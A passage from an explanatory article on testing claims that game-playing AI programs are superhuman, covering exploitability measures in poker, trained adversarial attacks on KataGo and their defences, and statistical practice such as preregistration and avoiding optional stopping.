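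Over all six possible deals, this best response breaks even. A program that bluffed with only a third of its jacks would win at least 1/18 of a chip per hand on average against any opponent, which is the most any strategy can guarantee. The first program's exploitability in this seat is therefore 1/18, or about 0.056 chips per hand. In bigger games nobody knows the guaranteed amount beforehand, so Johanson and colleagues add the best responses' winnings from both seats. One seat's advantage is the other's disadvantage, so the two cancel in the sum.

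### Why limit hold'em is small enough

Heads-up limit hold'em has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ game states. Checking three billion of them a second would take ten years. Johanson and colleagues cut the work to 76 days on one processor, or just over a day on 72, with four shortcuts:

1. They went through the sequences of public events (bets and shared cards) and handled all of a player's possible hands together, up to 1,326 at a time.
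2. They sorted the hands by strength at the end of each sequence, so that they did not have to compare every pair. This made that step 7.7 times faster.
3. They merged situations that differ only in the names of the suits, which made the tree 21.5 times smaller.
4. They split the rest into 24,570 parts that separate processors could work on.

These shortcuts keep the answer exact, but they are far from enough for full no-limit hold'em, where players can bet almost any number of chips. Brown and Sandholm put that game at 10¹⁶¹ decision points, compared with about 3 × 10¹⁴ for limit hold'em. In Stratego, the calculation would have to list more than 10³³ arrangements of hidden pieces instead of the possible hands. Go has no hidden information, but *Approximate exploitability* puts it at roughly 10¹⁷⁰ decision points.

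Most other games with exact results are tiny. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, published software that makes this calculation in 30 to 90 seconds for each of five games, including noughts and crosses with hidden moves. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a hidden-move version of the board game Hex on a 3×3 board, the largest that fitted its computing budget.

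### Cepheus

Cepheus, the University of Alberta's limit hold'em program, learned by playing against itself. For each decision, it kept a running total of how much better each alternative would have done, and it chose the alternatives with higher totals more often. After it had trained for 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores, Bowling and colleagues calculated that a perfect opponent would win 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand from it. At a table with a $10 big blind, that is about one cent a hand.

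A game is weakly solved when somebody has found a strategy for each side that guarantees the value of the game from the start. Cepheus falls just short of that, so Bowling and colleagues call limit hold'em "essentially weakly solved", meaning that a human lifetime of play could not reveal the shortfall with 95% confidence. They imagine someone who plays the best response without a single mistake, 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years:

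200 × 12 × 365 × 70 ≈ 61 million hands

The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average over that lifetime of 61,320,000 hands has a standard error of 5/√61,320,000 big blinds, or 0.64 thousandths of a big blind (mbb). To pass a one-sided test at the 5% level, the average win must be at least 1.64 standard errors, or 1.05 mbb per hand, and Cepheus's expected loss is slightly smaller than that. After 70 years, the perfect opponent would still have about a 6% chance of being behind.

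The figure of 0.986 does not depend on the lifetime cut-off, which is arbitrary, and two computers could play far more hands. It also does not depend on how strong, tired or lucky any human opponent was. No strategy earns more than the best response, so the limit applies to every professional, every other program and anyone who takes up poker in the future. Readers still have to trust the software, which the researchers checked on small games and against independent calculations for simple strategies.

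The calculation doesn't show how much Cepheus would win from people. The university let people play against it on a website, and an extended version of *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) reports results for the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands. The researchers used half of each player's hands to sort the players into five groups and the other half to measure the results, so that lucky players would not make the top group look better than it was. Cepheus won 225 mbb per hand from the weakest group and 87 from the strongest. Professionals commonly aim to win 50 from a weaker opponent. Nobody knows how many of the website's players were experts, so the results add little support to the claim that no person can beat Cepheus by more than a tiny amount.

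A match can reveal little about how much a program would lose to a perfect opponent, as earlier limit programs show. The table gives results in mbb per hand. The losses to Cepheus were each measured over a million mirrored deals, with 95% intervals of about ±2 to ±3.

| Program | Loss to a best response | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris (2007) | 276 | 26 |
| Polaris (2008) | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean (2009) | 441 | 19 |
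| Hyperborean (2010) | 135 | 11 |
| Hyperborean (2011) | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR (2012) | 37 | 9 |
| Cepheus (2014) | 0.986 | – |

The 2008 version of Polaris narrowly beat professionals even though a perfect opponent could have won 235 mbb per hand from it. The 2009 Hyperborean was by far the most exploitable program in the table, yet it lost less to Cepheus than the programs before it did. Cepheus plays close to an equilibrium and does not adjust its play to exploit an opponent's particular mistakes.

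### Local best response

For no-limit hold'em, Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced an opponent called local best response. It can look up the program's probabilities but not its cards, and it plays ordinary hands as follows:

1. At the start of a hand, it treats every pair of cards the program could hold as equally likely.
2. After each action by the program, it looks up how often the program would have done that with each pair, and updates the probabilities.
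3. For each bet it could make, it works out how often the program would fold, and how often it would win if the program called and neither side bet again.
4. It chooses the action with the highest expected profit, or folds if no action has a positive one.

Suppose there are 10 chips in the pot and local best response is considering a bet of 10. The program would fold 60% of the time, and when it called, local best response would win 30% of the time. The bet is worth

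0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10) = 5.6 chips

If it would win 45% of the time by checking to the end, checking is worth 4.5 chips, so it bets.

Lisý and Bowling tested local best response on two older Hyperborean programs and on Slumbot and Act1, which finished second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. They also tested it on a program that distinguished every possible hand but included only two bet sizes, the size of the pot and all-in. The table shows how much local best response won, in mbb per hand, under different restrictions. In the columns marked "late", it could only check or call in the first two betting rounds.

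| Program | Fold or call only | Pot and all-in bets, late | 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 56 bet sizes, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 619 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 574 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot | 522 | 4,020 | 763 | 3,763 |
| Act1 | 407 | 2,597 | 2,429 | 3,302 |
| Full-card program | −424 | −536 | 1,607 | 2,403 |

Each of the four competition programs lost more than 3,180 mbb per hand in its worst column, over four times the 750 it would lose by folding every hand. Yet less than 24 mbb per hand had separated the top three programs in their 2016 matches. Most of the losses appeared even when the opponent used only pot-sized and all-in bets, which the programs had almost certainly prepared for. The main weakness was therefore that the programs grouped similar hands and played them all alike, rather than the rounding of unfamiliar bets that had hurt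 Claudico.

### Why resisting an attack proves little

Local best response plays legal poker, so its average winnings are a lower bound on what a perfect opponent would win, but the bound can be very loose. Against the full-card program, it lost 536 mbb per hand when it used only pot-sized and all-in bets, while a true best response with the same choice of bets would have won 90. With more bet sizes, local best response won 2,403. A developer who had tried only the first setting could have concluded that the program was hard to exploit.

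More bet sizes can also make the attack less effective. When local best response could use all 56 bet sizes from the first round, it won only 619 from Hyperborean 2013, because it bet too early and the program folded while the pot was still small. Developers using the method should therefore try many settings and report the largest loss they find.

Researchers still use this calculation for other games. *PokaiTrainer* (2026), which covers a program for competitive Pokémon battles, gives an attacking opponent the probabilities of the program's possible actions at every decision. On a scale from −1 to 1, the attacker gained 0.117 per decision when the program always chose its most likely action, but only 0.0004 when it randomised as its own calculations recommended. But the attacker relied on the program's simplified model of the battle, so the second figure doesn't cover anything the model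 left out.

Claims about no-limit poker programs still rely heavily on match results. In *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) used one graphics card to train a program that performs on par with the latest Slumbot. The 2016 Slumbot could lose heavily, so matching its successor is not evidence that a program is hard to exploit.

### Learning a best response

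Local best response relies on a rule of thumb specific to poker. *Approximate exploitability* replaces that rule with an attacker, a program that learns to beat the one under test. Once the tested program stops changing, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment and learn by trial and error, as in a single-player game. The attacker also searches ahead, using the tested program's move probabilities to guess what that program is holding.

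In two small games, the learned attackers won between 86% and nearly 100% of what an exact best response would. In a simplified form of no-limit hold'em, the learned attacker took 99% of the possible winnings from a player who acted at random, compared with 65% for local best response. Against a player who always called, the learned attacker took 69% and local best response took 99%, because local best response assumes that its opponent will always call.

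Training an attacker can be slow. For one small poker game, it took 150 seconds, while an exact calculation took 30 millionths of a second. An attacker's failure is also hard to interpret. In chess, the attacker learned to beat a program that had trained on 50,000 batches of positions, but not the same program after 100,000 or more. That program was still beatable, since it could not defeat the stronger settings of Stockfish, a standard chess engine. The researchers suspect that the attacker never won a game and so had nothing to learn from.

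*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained similar attackers against Solly, the Liar's Poker program. They won about 0.25 units per round against its more advanced versions, and a better attacker might have won more.

### Checking every move

Exploitability is a crude measure in chess or Go. If a program always plays the same way and one line of play beats it, a perfect opponent wins every game, so the program is as exploitable as one that resigns on its first move. Where an exact solver exists, counting the program's mistakes is more informative.

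Kong and colleagues trained Connect Four programs that matched the solver on about 79% of turns in complete games, but in only 33 of 56 positions reached by random moves. The solver ranks quick wins above slow ones, so some of the moves that didn't match may still have been winning.

Chomp allows a cleaner test. Players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it along with everything below and to its right, and whoever takes the poisoned corner loses. Each move from a winning position either keeps the win or gives it to the opponent. When the standard AlphaZero-style program was in a winning position, it kept the win on 61% of its turns on a 9×10 board and 47% on a 10×11 board. Its first move gave up the win in all 120 games on these boards.

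Such mistakes can go unnoticed when a program plays itself. In Connect Four, the solver classified 814 positions as lost for the side to move, but that side still won from 117 of them because the other side also made a mistake.

Kong and colleagues then trained a Chomp program with hints from the solver. It played all 60 of its games on the larger board perfectly, but found a correct move in only 29 of 35 randomly generated positions. A program can therefore have a perfect record from the normal starting position and still make mistakes in positions it rarely reaches. The study shows that self-play can leave many mistakes behind, but it doesn't measure how often a program above human level makes them, because none of these programs played against people.

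### Whether an exploitable program can be superhuman

A poker program could beat every human specialist in long, fair matches and still lose three big blinds per hand to a best response. It would be superhuman if the word means better than the best people. People cannot calculate a best response at the table, and Johanson and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone could win the full amount without knowing the program's complete strategy in advance. Human champions may be just as exploitable, but nobody can check without a complete list of the probabilities with which they choose each action. *Approximate exploitability* points out that a strong chess program with one losing line is obviously a better player than one that always resigns, although a perfect opponent would beat both.

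If "superhuman" means that no opponent can win much, the program does not qualify. The best response to it is a legal way to play that the human specialists did not find. An attacker may not need to find the full best response. Local best response looks only one action ahead, but it still won several big blinds per hand from some of the best programs of 2016.

The first meaning is closer to how most people use the word, and a good match result is enough to support it. The second requires an upper bound on exploitability. Cepheus has such a bound, but no match can provide one. Rudolph and colleagues observe that in complex games, programs with low exploitability tend to beat their opponents reliably in practice.

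## Searching for strategies that beat the system

Go is too large for an exact best-response calculation, so researchers checking a Go program for serious weaknesses have to look for an opponent that beats it. Wang and colleagues did this by training their adversarial policy against KataGo, and several of them later tried to build Go programs that could resist such attacks.

### Training the attacker

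The attacker's opponent was a frozen copy of KataGo. Because KataGo is open source, Wang and colleagues could give its neural network any position and see which moves it favoured. They did not let the attacker read the network's weights, and during games the attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The attacker had the same basic design as KataGo: a neural network that suggests moves and judges positions, and a search that tries out continuations. Its network was much smaller, with 6 blocks of layers compared with KataGo's 40, and it started out playing at random. Its training differed from KataGo's in three ways:

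1. It played against KataGo instead of against itself, and learned only from its own moves. Learning from both sides' moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo.
2. Whenever its search reached a position where KataGo was to move, it asked KataGo's network for the move. An ordinary program's search assumes that the opponent would play as the program itself would.
3. It faced easy opponents first. It began with an early version of KataGo that did no searching, and moved on to a stronger version each time it won more than half its games. Once it was playing the strongest network, the researchers raised KataGo's search in steps to 131,072 visits per move. (Visits are roughly the number of positions a program examines before it moves.)

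The attacker's predictions of KataGo's moves were imperfect because they left out KataGo's search. Running a full KataGo search inside the attacker's own search would have been far too slow.

The strongest attacker took 2,223 GPU-days to train, where a GPU-day is one day of work by a V100 graphics chip. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo had taken at least 15,881 GPU-days, so training the attacker took at most 14% as much computing. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) put KataGo's training at 21,681 GPU-days, which lowers the share to about 10%. The attacker learned from about a million games and KataGo from 57 million.

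The first weakness found with this method was minor. With only 20 GPU-days of training, an attacker learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo did not search, but almost none when KataGo searched even a little. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and trained a new attacker, which found a much more serious weakness.

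### A ring of stones

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. If the opponent fills them all, the group comes off the board.

The attacker first builds a small group in an area that KataGo controls. KataGo surrounds it, and KataGo's own stones gradually form a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and starts filling its liberties. KataGo usually has many chances to save the ring, for example by capturing the small group inside it, but it plays elsewhere. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until just before it loses the ring, and with it the game. According to the Go expert on the research team, someone who has played for a few months might see the danger.

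David Wu, who created KataGo, gave a likely explanation in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 essay about the attack. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer passes information only between neighbouring points on the board. The network could count a group's liberties by moving from stone to stone, adding the liberties next to each one to a running total. This works for a line or a branching shape, but in a ring the total can keep circulating and count the same liberties repeatedly, which makes the group look safer than it is.

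Wu was more than 70% confident that this was broadly right. When he edited a position to break the ring without changing the rest of the fight, the misjudgement consistently disappeared. He also estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so KataGo's training rarely rewarded a better way of counting.

### Win rates and transfer

The table shows the attacker's results against KataGo without the rule against early passing. The attacker always used 600 visits per move. The intervals are Clopper–Pearson.

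| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 | 99.6% to 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 | 96.1% to 98.2% |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 | 69% to 91% |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 | 58% to 84% |

More search helped KataGo but did not fully protect it, even at 10 million visits. At that setting, it examined nearly 17,000 times as many positions as the attacker and would have needed over an hour per move on a good home computer. Wang and colleagues also took five positions in which KataGo had made its losing mistake at 1 million visits and retested them with a billion, and it chose a losing move in all five.

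The same attacker, with no further training, won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other strong Go programs. These win rates are low, but the attacker was still predicting its opponents' moves as if it were playing KataGo. The rates are also far higher than its ordinary ability would suggest. One of the researchers, a weak amateur, had beaten the attacker himself. In a reply to the essay, he calculated that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human, the same rate the attacker achieved against ELF OpenGo, would rank in the top 250.

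### How strong KataGo was at these settings

The attack matters for claims of superhuman play only if KataGo was better than people at the settings where it lost. Wang and colleagues did not arrange a match between this version and top professionals. They estimated its Elo rating from results between programs, starting from one set of games with people:

1. ELF OpenGo, using 80,000 visits, had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players. The researchers assumed that it would beat the best human at least 90% of the time. That put it about 400 points above the best human's rating of 3,845, at 4,245.
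2. A later version of ELF OpenGo was 150 points stronger. An early KataGo network was about as strong as that version, so it also got 4,395 at 80,000 visits.
3. Cutting that KataGo network's search from 80,000 visits to 1,600 would cost it about 834 points.
4. The network that the attacker faced, playing without search, won 27 of 3,200 games against the early network at 1,600 visits, a gap of about 823 points.

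This leaves the network without search at 4,395 − 834 − 823 = 2,738, the level of a weak professional. In further games between programs, the network rated about 3,063 with a search of 8 visits, within the world's top 500, and about 4,500 with 512. Wang and colleagues concluded that it was superhuman with 128 or more visits.

The estimate that ELF OpenGo is 400 points above the best human is uncertain. Its 20–0 record is compatible with a true win rate as low as 83%, which would reduce that margin to 277 points and lower all the later ratings by 123 points. KataGo at 512 visits would still be more than 500 points above the best human, and the attacker's main results came against KataGo at 4,096 visits or more.

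The estimate also assumes that strength is transitive, which the attack contradicts. By the same reasoning, the attacker's 97.3% win rate would put it more than 600 points above KataGo, at over 5,100. That would make it the strongest Go player on record, yet beginners can beat it. The reasoning is more believable for programs that learned to play Go well in general, because none of them was trained to exploit a weakness in another.

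*Approximate exploitability* describes a similar attacker, which won 65% of its games against a copy of AlphaZero using 800 visits. Wang and colleagues estimated that copy's strength in several ways. Their estimates ranged from about 300th in the world to slightly better than Lee Sedol, so it is unclear whether the attacker beat a superhuman program.

### Playing the attack by hand

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the research team, studied the attacker's games and learned to play the strategy himself. He played without computer help. *Human games*, a page on the team's website, reports that he won 14 of 15 games on a public server against JBXKata005, a bot running a customised KataGo. It was the strongest bot available there at the time, and its operator had no connection to the research. In the one game he lost, he captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere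 to win.

Pelrine also beat the same bot after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A top professional with that advantage would almost certainly beat anyone, human or machine. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each, and won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. Other people have since used ring attacks to beat several more programs, including FineArt, made by the Chinese company Tencent.

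The trained attacker, by contrast, is a poor Go player. Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice, played it twice and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The team then put it on the same public server for a month, where it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level, after more than 2,300 games. It was at some disadvantage in these games because it predicted people's moves as if they were KataGo's, but apart from the trap, it did not play well against KataGo either.

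### Three defences

Tseng and colleagues tested three ways of making a Go program resist these attacks, and trained new attackers against each.

KataGo's developers had already started using the simplest defence, positional adversarial training. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's practice games, at first 0.08%, began with a ring already on the board. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but retrained attackers still won. One of them exploited a different weakness with the "gift" attack, which sets up positions in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. KataGo's developers added positions from the new attacks to the training in February 2024, but another ring attack beat the May 2024 version.

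In iterated adversarial training, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker until it stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. Each version of KataGo learned to beat the attacker it had trained against, but an attacker trained in a further round beat the final version. The defence also seems to have made KataGo slightly worse at ordinary Go, since the original network won 66% of its games against the final one when both used 4,096 visits.

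The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. If Wu's explanation were complete, this change might have removed the weakness. The researchers estimated that the new program was about as strong as a top professional at 32,768 visits. According to *Vision transformer*, another page on the team's website, it won two of three games against professionals at a higher setting. It lost the first of two games against Ryan Li after an opening pattern that had troubled earlier programs, and won the second after Li agreed to avoid that pattern.

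A retrained ring attack also beat this program, and Pelrine beat it by hand, so the convolutional design cannot be the only cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays copies of itself may rarely see a ring under attack. This fits the other half of Wu's explanation, that training included too few such positions.

The table shows the main attacks. The cost is the attacker's total training as a share of the training of the program it attacked.

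| Defence | Attack | Program's visits | Attacker's win rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positional (May 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| Positional (December 2023) | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Positional (December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Positional (December 2023) | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Positional (May 2024) | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Positional (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
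| Iterated | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Iterated | Ring, from a new attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The original attacker won 72% of its games against undefended KataGo at 10 million visits, and none of the attacks on defended versions of KataGo won that often, even at only 65,536 visits.

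The attacker in the last row took more than four times as much computing to train as the transformer program. Most of that went into training the original KataGo attacker. Retraining it took about 410 GPU-days, compared with 563 for the transformer program itself. The total matters because someone with enough computing power could always train a copy of the program, and the copy would win half its games. An attack therefore shows little about a program's weaknesses if it takes more computing than the program did and wins by playing good Go. This attacker won with the same ring trick, so it had found a real weakness.

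### KataGo since 2024

KataGo is still improving. Its training site lists a network released in March 2026 as its strongest, and its May release added experimental support for training transformers, according to the release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026).

The most recent KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. They did not test the larger and stronger series of networks that KataGo had just introduced. Their results give reason to suspect that the newest network has similar weaknesses, but do not prove that it does. The official ratings cannot settle the question because, according to the KataGo site, they come only from games between KataGo networks, none of which is built to trap the others.

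Newer evidence about ordinary play comes from July 2026, when Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone head start. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that he needed a handicap because people can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts the value of the two stones at about 17 points. Shin also had five hours per game plus extra time, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during his turns.

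*'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that Shin lost the first game and won the other two. Three games are too few to show who was better at this handicap, since an equal player would win at least two of them half the time. But the organisers' choice of handicap suggests that KataGo is better than the best professionals. Shin needed two extra stones and much more time to have a good chance against KataGo, while Pelrine, an amateur, beat a KataGo bot after giving it nine stones.

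### The argument over "superhuman"

Both sides of the argument accept these results. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* uses them to argue that a program isn't superhuman if strong amateurs can beat it again and again. By this definition, a superhuman program has to beat people however they play.

One reader objected that people had not really found the strategy, since it came from a training run like KataGo's own that used a significant share of KataGo's computing budget. The essay's author compared this to preparing for a chess game against Magnus Carlsen. A player who won by studying Carlsen's games with a computer and finding a flaw in his favourite opening would still have beaten him. The reader replied that querying a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times would be a borderline case.

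The objection applies to how the attack was discovered, but less to how it is used. Pelrine learned the strategy from game records, as players have always done, and used it to beat JBXKata005, a bot that the attacker had never trained against. He did not need access to the bot's internals or millions of practice games. Now that the strategy is public, other players can learn it too.

The comparison with Carlsen also favors the program. A human champion who lost to an unusual trap would study the game and probably avoid the trap next time. A frozen program will fall for it again until its developers retrain it, and retrained programs have so far remained vulnerable to new versions of the trap.

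Others use "superhuman" to mean that a program is better than people in normal play. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Adam Gleave, who worked on the attacks, said his team had started to write "typically superhuman". The evidence supports these narrower claims, and Shin's handicap is consistent with them.

Tseng and colleagues propose a stricter standard. They call a program "human-robust" if a person of ordinary skill could never take over partway through a game and reliably get a much better result. The person must see the right move without relying on hindsight or a lucky guess. None of the programs they tested met this standard, because even an amateur would know to save the ring. A program could fail it without ever losing to an unaided human, if a trained attacker could lead it into such a position.

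### OpenAI Five and the public

OpenAI used a different kind of search for Dota 2, a game between two teams of five. On 13 April 2019, its program OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. Players normally choose from well over 100 heroes, characters with different abilities, but OpenAI Five had learned to play only 17, so both teams had to choose from those. The win is therefore weak evidence about the full game, in which OG could have picked heroes and combinations the program had never faced. Even for the restricted game, a 2–0 score is weak evidence, with a one-sided p-value of 0.25.

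A few days later, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five in an online event called the Arena. It reported that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games in four days and that the program won 99.4% of them. This win rate is a precise estimate, with an interval of about 99.2% to 99.6% if the games were independent. But most of the teams were presumably far weaker than OG, so the result mainly shows that the program was far better than the public.

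The system's 42 losses were to only 29 teams, so some teams must have beaten it more than once. Teams played just over two games each on average. If every team had played that many, with the same small chance of winning each one, almost every win would have gone to a different team. The repeat winners must therefore have been much stronger than the average team, found a strategy that worked, or played many more games. Distinguishing these explanations would require each team's full record and a rematch with the repeat winners.

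If one team had learned to beat OpenAI Five every time and had played it ten times, the system's overall loss rate would have risen by only 0.14 percentage points. The Arena was a good way to collect attempts from thousands of players, but the overall win rate is the wrong figure for judging whether any of them had found a weakness.

### People and trained attackers

People and trained attackers search for weaknesses in different ways. Niemeijer had 20 games to find one in Ataraxos, while the program trained to attack KataGo learned from about a million. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, with full access to its code, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the weaknesses they found before their attack. Few people would deliberately give away most of the board to build a small group that looks doomed, and anyone who tried it once and lost would have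 little reason to try again.

Once somebody has found a strategy, people can be better at adapting it. Pelrine won most of his games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, while the trained attacker won only 6% against it, though with a higher search limit. People also need far fewer examples. For the later attacks, *Positional adversarial training* records how many attempts Pelrine needed against the December 2023 version of KataGo:

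| Attack | KataGo's visits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gift | 1 | Won |
| Gift | 256 and 512 | Several failed attempts |
| Ring with a more complicated inside shape | 512 | Won after more than 20 attempts |
| Larger ring | 4,096 | Won on the third attempt |

If Pelrine had stopped after 20 tries at the more complicated ring, he might have concluded that people could not play that attack. He then used a different ring and, after only two failures, beat the same network running eight times as much search.

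### What a failed search shows

A failed search shows only that one attacker, with its particular training, did not find a weakness. A confidence interval for the win rate also applies only to that attacker. The original attacker lost all 50 games against the May 2023 version of KataGo at 32 visits, so the upper end of the 95% interval for its win rate was about 7%. After another 1,155 GPU-days of training, it won 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

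In the nine rounds of iterated training, the attackers from rounds five, six and eight did badly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat. Anyone who stopped after one of those rounds could have wrongly concluded that the defence had worked. The final attacker beat all of those versions, even when KataGo searched a lot. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training and that those versions had been no safer than the last version.

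Different attackers can also give opposite impressions of the same program. The attacker from the last round won 59% of its games against the final version of KataGo at 4,096 visits. A new attacker with a different starting point won 81% at 512 visits, but its training stalled with a 4% win rate at 4,096 visits. A developer who had trained only the new attacker would have thought KataGo was almost safe at 4,096 visits.

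The attacker trained to beat KataGo started against weak opponents, which gave it some wins to learn from. The chess attacker in *Approximate exploitability* may have lacked such wins. Simple attacks are an even weaker test. Wang and colleagues tried several handwritten ones, such as copying KataGo's moves in mirror image or playing around the edge of the board. None worked well once KataGo used even four visits of search per move, although the trained attacker could still beat it at 10 million visits.

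Trying many attackers is better than training one for longer, but the attackers have to suit the program under test. In an experiment outside board games, *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) trained six defended programs and tested them against 432 attackers with different training settings. The strongest 5% of attackers against each program overlapped little with the strongest 5% against the others. If a developer reuses the settings that beat an older version, the search may fail only because beating the new version takes different settings.

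A failed search is more convincing if it had the same access and at least as much computing power as searches that succeeded against similar programs, and if several attackers with different starting points all failed. The method should also be able to find a known weakness. For example, if it cannot beat the 2022 version of KataGo, its failure against a newer version is very weak evidence that the newer version is harder to exploit.

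## Writing the claim and publishing the evidence

Developers should word a claim so that outsiders who have the records can check it. For Libratus, the claim could read, "Over 20 days, the program, with overnight repairs, won 147 mbb per hand (95% interval 70 to 224) from four heads-up specialists in 120,000 mirrored hands." Outsiders cannot use the records to check Sandholm's broader claim about strategic reasoning.

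### What to publish

The table lists what outsiders need in order to check a result, with a case from earlier tests where each item mattered.

| What developers should publish | Where it mattered |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the program, and any changes during the test | Meta fixed and updated SearchBot while it was playing on webDiplomacy |
| The rules, including restrictions | OpenAI Five and OG chose from 17 heroes instead of more than 100 |
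| Hardware and thinking time | One KataGo network ranges from weak professional to far above the best human, depending on how much it searches |
| How they found and paid opponents | DeepStack's opponents only had to describe themselves as professionals |
| Every game, including excluded ones | Obscuro's developers threw out 17 of 117 games |
| The planned number of games | The developers of the Generals.io program added eight games against shimatetsu after the main test |
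| The statistical test, chosen beforehand | AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui is significant on the five slow games but not on all ten |
| Full game records | Korzekwa used replays to measure AlphaStar's speed in battle |

Developers can prove that they made the plan before the first game by putting a dated copy in a public registry beforehand. Scientists call this preregistration. For a short match, the plan could fit in one paragraph. It might commit the developers to playing 20 games whatever the score, restarting any game that a server fault ends before the tenth move, and reporting a one-sided binomial test that excludes draws. They can still run other analyses later if they label them as unplanned.

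The plan can also include a cryptographic fingerprint of the program, a short string computed from its files. Changing the files changes the string, so an auditor could later confirm which version played.

### Stopping when the score looks good

Developers who watch the score and stop at a good moment can get a significant result from a program that is no better than its opponent. Suppose a program and a champion are equally strong, the games are independent and there are no draws. The developers allow up to 20 games, run the one-sided binomial test after each one, and announce a win as soon as p falls below 0.05. They could stop at any of six scores:

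| Score | Games played | p-value | Chance of stopping there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 5 | 0.031 | 3.1% |
| 7–1 | 8 | 0.035 | 2.0% |
| 9–2 | 11 | 0.033 | 1.2% |
| 10–3 | 13 | 0.046 | 1.6% |
| 12–4 | 16 | 0.038 | 0.9% |
| 13–5 | 18 | 0.048 | 1.1% |

The last column comes from counting the sequences of wins and losses that reach each score without reaching an earlier stopping point. For 7–1, the single loss must come in the first five games, because otherwise the program would have led 5–0 and the developers would already have stopped. That leaves 5 of the 2⁸ = 256 possible sequences, or 2.0%.

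If the developers check for significance after every game, a player who is only equal to the opponent has a 9.9% chance of causing a false alarm within 20 games. A single test after game 20 would require 15 wins, which an equal player gets only 2.1% of the time. With a limit of 50 games, the false-alarm rate is 15.8%, compared with 3.2% for a single test at the end. With no limit, the developers are certain to get a significant result eventually.

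A reader who sees only a 5–0 score cannot tell whether the developers planned five games or stopped while they were ahead. The p-value of 0.031 is correct only if they planned five games.

Some tests allow early stopping. In one, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit and bets half of their money on the program in every game, at even odds. A win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss halves it. If the players are equal, the bets are fair, so the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20, however long the match lasts. The developers can therefore check after every game and stop if the gambler reaches that amount.

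The test requires stronger results in exchange for this freedom. A 5–0 lead gives the gambler only 7.6 units, and 13–5 gives 6.1. Obscuro's 16–4 would give 41 and Ataraxos's 15–1 would give 219, so both would pass. The developers have to fix the stakes before the match, or they could choose whichever stakes suit the result.

Selective reporting causes a similar problem. If developers test ten versions of a program, each exactly as good as the champion, in separate 20-game matches, there is a 19% chance that at least one version wins 15 games or more. If they publish only that match, readers can't tell that it was the best of ten. If they report all ten, they can correct for the number of attempts by dividing the 5% threshold by ten, which raises the number of wins a version needs from 15 to 17.

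### Standards for comparing people and machines

Most published standards cover tests in which people and programs answer the same questions, but much of the advice also applies to games. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) proposed three principles in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*. Researchers should design the test around the differences between human and machine abilities, give both sides matching trials, and follow good practice from psychology. That practice includes running a pilot, recruiting enough suitable people and reporting how much those people vary. Members of the research team should not be the human participants.

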